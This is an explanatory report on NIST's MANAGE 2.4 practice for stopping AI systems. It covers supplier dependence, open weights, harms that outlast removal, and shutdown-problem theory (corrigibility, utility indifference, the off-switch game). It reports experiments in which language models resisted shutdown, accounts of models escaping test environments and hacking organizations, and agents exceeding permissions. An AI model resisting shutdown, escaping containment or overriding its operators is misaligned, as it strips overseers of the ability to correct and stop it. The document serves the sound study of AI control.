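Random samples are a poor test of how a system handles rare situations. Waymo updated its software after the first freeway pause and returned to freeways, but its cars entered another construction closure in November. Closures make up a tiny share of the miles its cars drive, so even a very good average safety record is weak evidence of how they handle one. A criterion for return should include tests on many staged closures, with different signs, cones and police instructions.

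Practice 7 of the key practices is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming an agent's activity. The retailer could bring the agent back first without its refund credential, then with a low refund limit, and finally with full access. It could also set a stricter monitoring threshold during this period.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executive involvement suits a restart, which can wait for a briefing. An emergency stop often can't wait, so the operator on duty should keep the authority to order one.

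### When a supplier controls the model

An organization that rents a model can always stop using it, but has less control over the replacement. During the GPT-4o episode, only OpenAI could restore the earlier version in ChatGPT. A supplier can also retire an old version that a customer planned to fall back on, or withdraw the current one, as Anthropic had to do. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a mandatory kill switch could disrupt organizations around the world and says they need a plan for a shutdown.

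NIST's Playbook entry on third-party resources suggests that organizations verify their contingency processes for mission-critical systems from other companies. A contract can require the supplier to give notice before it retires a version, keep logs after an incident and provide a contact who answers at night. However, no contract would have kept Anthropic's models available against a government order, so a critical service also needs a fallback that uses a different supplier or no AI. NIST's bulletin lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as another area for future work.

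### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer that publishes its weights, or loses them in a leak, in effect cannot shut down the systems that others build with them, as the University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and colleagues, 2025) points out. The profile, which adapts the AI RMF, recommends releasing a model in stages, with controlled access first, so that serious problems can surface while the developer can still withdraw it.

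For organizations that use a model, however, open weights can make MANAGE 2.4 easier to meet. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can stop it at any level, preserve an exact copy as evidence and keep last year's version as a fallback for as long as it likes. No supplier can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. This control helps users who want to fix a fault, but it also means the developer cannot stop a copy that someone wants to use to cause harm.

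### Effects that outlast removal

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh, Metcalf and colleagues, 2022) studies a system whose effects continued after its removal. In 2020 the pandemic forced the cancellation of A-level exams, British school-leaving exams taken in more than 160 countries. Teachers predicted grades and ranked their students, and an algorithm adjusted the grades based partly on each school's past results. After protests around the world, exam authorities dropped the algorithm and relied on the teachers' grades.

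Ehsan and colleagues conducted 47 interviews over more than a year of work with people in Bangladesh affected by the grading. They found that dropping the algorithm did not undo its effects on students, teachers and parents. Part of the reason is that teachers had prepared the replacement grades as input for the algorithm. A corrected grade also doesn't restore a university place that has already gone to someone else. The interviews show why turning a system off is not enough to repair the harm, though they can't establish how common each kind of harm was.

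NIST's Playbook cites the paper under the heading "Post-Decommission", but in the references for MANAGE 2.2, not MANAGE 2.4. The eight actions NIST suggests for MANAGE 2.4 do not include finding and compensating people the system has harmed, and an organization should add this step. If the bank withdraws its fraud model, it should look for customers whose cards the model wrongly blocked. It should also check whether it trained other models on the faulty scores, since those models may repeat the errors.

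### Whether a stop can contain an incident

Smith (2026) argues in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that the kill switch is "dead" but containment is not. Events in the summer of 2026 support part of this criticism. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. A kill switch doesn't help with an incident that nobody has noticed, and switching off a model doesn't return stolen data or close the accounts it opened on other companies' machines.

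NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents access only to what their tasks require, restricting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and blocking channels through which they could copy a model's weights or run it unmonitored. Setting these limits in advance reduces the damage an agent can do before anyone notices and leaves fewer places to search afterwards.

But an organization that limits a system still needs a way to stop it. A contained agent can still misuse the access it needs for its job. If the retailer's agent began refunding every order, for example, staff would have to revoke its credential. In the GPT-4o case, the harm came from the model's ordinary conversations with users, not from an escape, and the remedy was to replace the faulty version. Smith's criticism is strongest for capable agents with broad access to networks. It is much weaker for claims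 systems, fraud models and chatbots, because the organization knows where they are running and can turn them off.

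## When the system itself may resist shutdown

The actions NIST suggests for MANAGE 2.4 all address technical or organizational obstacles to a stop, such as a missing backup or an outdated threshold. None addresses resistance by the system itself. That omission is safe for a fraud model, which turns payments into scores and can't affect the bank's controls. It is less safe for an agent that can run commands and change settings, perhaps on the machines that staff would use to stop it.

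### Why a system might avoid shutdown

A system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Thornley contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with "Robot", an imaginary agent. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and has no way to prevent it, so people alone decide whether it stops. Robot knows about its off switch and may be able to disable it, so whether it stops also depends on what it wants, or at least acts as if it wants.

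An organization can make shutdown reliable in two ways. It can build a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the system does, such as a power switch controlled from a machine the system can't reach. Or it can use a system disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or steering the people responsible for it, which researchers call corrigibility. NIST's suggestions for MANAGE 2.4 address only the mechanism, while most of the theory is about corrigibility.

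### Corrigibility and paying for shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions. A corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

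An agent that stops on command, but leaves a helper program running that ignores the command, fails the last condition.

Soares and colleagues then study a simpler problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and chooses whatever action gives it the highest expected score. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and do its normal work otherwise. It should not prevent or cause the button press, and any system it builds should obey the button too.

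The difficulty is how much to pay the agent for shutting down. Suppose it expects a score of 100 from finishing its work. If shutting down earns only 20, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 500, it gains by getting someone to press the button, and it might do harm on purpose to alarm its programmers. It has no reason to interfere if shutting down also earns 100. But the score it expects from its work will change as it goes along, so the payment has to change too. A technique called utility indifference does this by adding a correction to the agent's score for shutting down:

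correction = score expected if nobody presses the button − score expected from shutting down

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press. This only partly meets their requirements, for two reasons.

One problem is that the agent has no incentive to pass its shutdown behavior on to the systems it builds. For example, it might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button takes even slightly more effort, the agent will leave that feature out, because the correction to its score makes up for anything it would lose at shutdown. Pressing the button would then stop the agent but leave the machines running.

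The other is that the agent can influence which situations count in the correction. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the score expected if nobody presses the button would rise to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails, which breaks the rule against causing a press.

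### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn from experience to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it receives nothing. The average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted it to prefer carrying boxes.

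Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. It updates its estimates as if its next action will be the best one available, even when an operator imposes a different action. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the action that actually follows, so interruptions bias it, but a small change fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that is too complex to run on any real computer.

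The proofs require that the button sometimes fail early in training, so that the system can explore enough to learn. The failure rate then falls toward zero. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which developers mostly use when they train language models with reinforcement learning.

### Later work on the shutdown problem

Thornley's 2024 paper proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues' results. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Finally, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control what happens to the button later. This is awkward for developers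 because patience is useful in an agent that carries out long projects.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would rather collect five coins in ten minutes than three coins in ten minutes, but it has no preference between running for ten minutes and running for an hour. Shutdown shortens its run, so the agent has no reason to resist. Thornley argues that the agent would still be useful.

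Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's proposal would be less useful than he suggests. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents along these lines in a simple coin-collecting game, and the agents scored close to the maximum on the researchers' chosen measures. But Thorstad points out that these measures compare an agent only with others whose games last equally long. When an agent can extend its game, this training makes it choose at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long one offers far more coins. An organization would have to decide whether easier shutdown is worth that loss of performance.

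### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores whether uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

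Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who always judges rightly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth the most because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Now suppose the person errs with probability e, by blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

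0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The limit becomes stricter as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
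| 100% | 10 | 10 | never pays |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only if the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the person might make a mistake. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead an overconfident robot to bypass a competent operator. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions.

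The main published objection is that the robot's uncertainty has to be of the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers agents whose programmers have made a mistake. In one example, there is a 10% chance of a sign error that makes the agent count a harm as a benefit. In 5% of all cases, the error leads the agent to ignore an order to shut down and cause a loss of 50. The average loss of 2.5 is greater than the most the person can gain from the agent, which is 2, so it would be better not to use the agent at all.

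In the worked example above, a programming error might make the robot certain that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −10. The robot would then learn nothing from the person's objection. This is a serious weakness, since people need an off switch most when the agent's goals are wrong.

Carey finds that a hard-coded shutdown, which takes the decision away from the agent, makes the agent worth using again, with an average gain of 0.9. This approach requires only one small part of the system to be correct, rather than the agent's entire model of what people value. But the losses return if the agent can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order works.

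Even an agent with the right goals may not defer to a person. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that some decision rules, including ones that give extra weight to the worst case, can make an agent prefer not to learn what the person thinks. An agent may also mistake a "no" for a "yes". *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. For example, a user knows which operating system a computer runs, while the agent knows which one its file-deletion code was written for. The best plan for both can then be for the agent to sometimes act without asking, even if the user is perfectly rational.

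### Experiments on language models

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, which describes the model's testing and risks, includes a test set in a fictional workplace. In that test, the model acted against a supervisor who was planning to shut it down.

Thorstad describes a later study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive so far. They gave 13 leading models a list of math problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. They counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

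The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Instructions to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they put shutdown above everything else.

A competing explanation is that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They had a task to finish, and nothing in the original instructions indicated that a shutdown mattered more. Thorstad reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown proceed. It also disappeared when the models were told why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system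 would replace them. A model with a strong drive to preserve itself should have resisted more after being told this, so the result supports the confusion explanation.

Grok 4 resisted shutdown in two-thirds of runs despite an instruction that shutdown should go ahead even if the task was left unfinished. That instruction seems to make clear which had priority. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad answers that most of the resistance came from one model out of 13, in a single task where continuing did no significant harm.

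Confusion is the better explanation for most of these results, but it only partly reassures an operator, because a system that misunderstands an order to stop still keeps running. Staff in an emergency may not phrase an order perfectly or have time to give reasons. Even at a 2% failure rate, about ten agents would keep running if a company tried to stop 500 at once.

Test results may also understate the problem. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a low rate of resistance is hard to interpret. Suspicion could also raise the rate, if a model treats an obviously artificial shutdown as part of a puzzle. Barrett and colleagues expanded their 2025 profile of the AI RMF to cover situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and sandbagging, deliberate underperformance in a test.

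### Control incidents

The October 2026 key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call this kind of event a control incident. They define it as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine the limits its operator has set, whether to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and an event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the organization.

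"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies do not treat the agent's behavior as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. A control incident may involve no hacking, as when an agent makes an unauthorized payment or contacts someone outside the company without permission.

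A control incident differs from the performance failures that MANAGE 2.4 most obviously covers. The insurer's claims system could reach a 5% error rate without exceeding its permissions. The retailer's agent could issue every refund correctly but give itself access to the payment records, and a threshold based on errors would never trigger a stop.

MANAGE 2.4 can still cover the second case if the organization documents the agent's permissions and its duty to accept a shutdown as part of its intended use. The organization should then treat any attempt to interfere with a shutdown as grounds for intervention, however good the agent's other results are. It should also record near-misses, which the agencies define as events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. For example, an agent's failed attempt to change its permissions lets the organization find a problem before the agent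 causes any damage.

### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Critics have good reasons to doubt the theory's most alarming conclusions. Thorstad argues that a system may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh staying switched on. An urgent shutdown request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about consequences should consider that evidence. On this view, ordinary engineering and clear instructions may be enough, and training methods that make agents less useful may not be justified.

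Thorstad, however, is arguing against the claim that systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad doesn't expect opponents to dispute the weaker claim that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist in some situations. Even the weaker claim matters for MANAGE 2.4, because a refund agent that resists shutdown is a problem for the retailer even if it poses no danger to humanity.

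More capable agents also make reliable shutdown mechanisms harder to engineer. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organizations to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. A mechanism that stops today's agent may therefore fail to stop a more capable successor. Soares and colleagues go further, arguing that it is unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but lacks the means, because a smarter system might find a way around restrictions that seemed secure.

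But organizations cannot yet buy or verify the proposed alternative, a system with no incentive to resist shutdown. Carey's results suggest relying on a simple stop outside the agent's control and treating good behavior as a secondary safeguard. Ordinary engineering is enough for claims systems and fraud models. For an agent that can write code or change permissions, it is enough only while the stop remains out of the agent's reach, and the organization has to check this again whenever it upgrades the model or gives the agent a new tool.

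The agencies recommend that people, and AI systems where safe, try to defeat the controls before an organization relies on them. The retailer could also try stop orders, from carefully worded to hurried, while its agent works on realistic tasks in a test environment. It would need many trials, since a few could easily miss a 2% failure rate. It should test the outside stop separately, without warning the agent.
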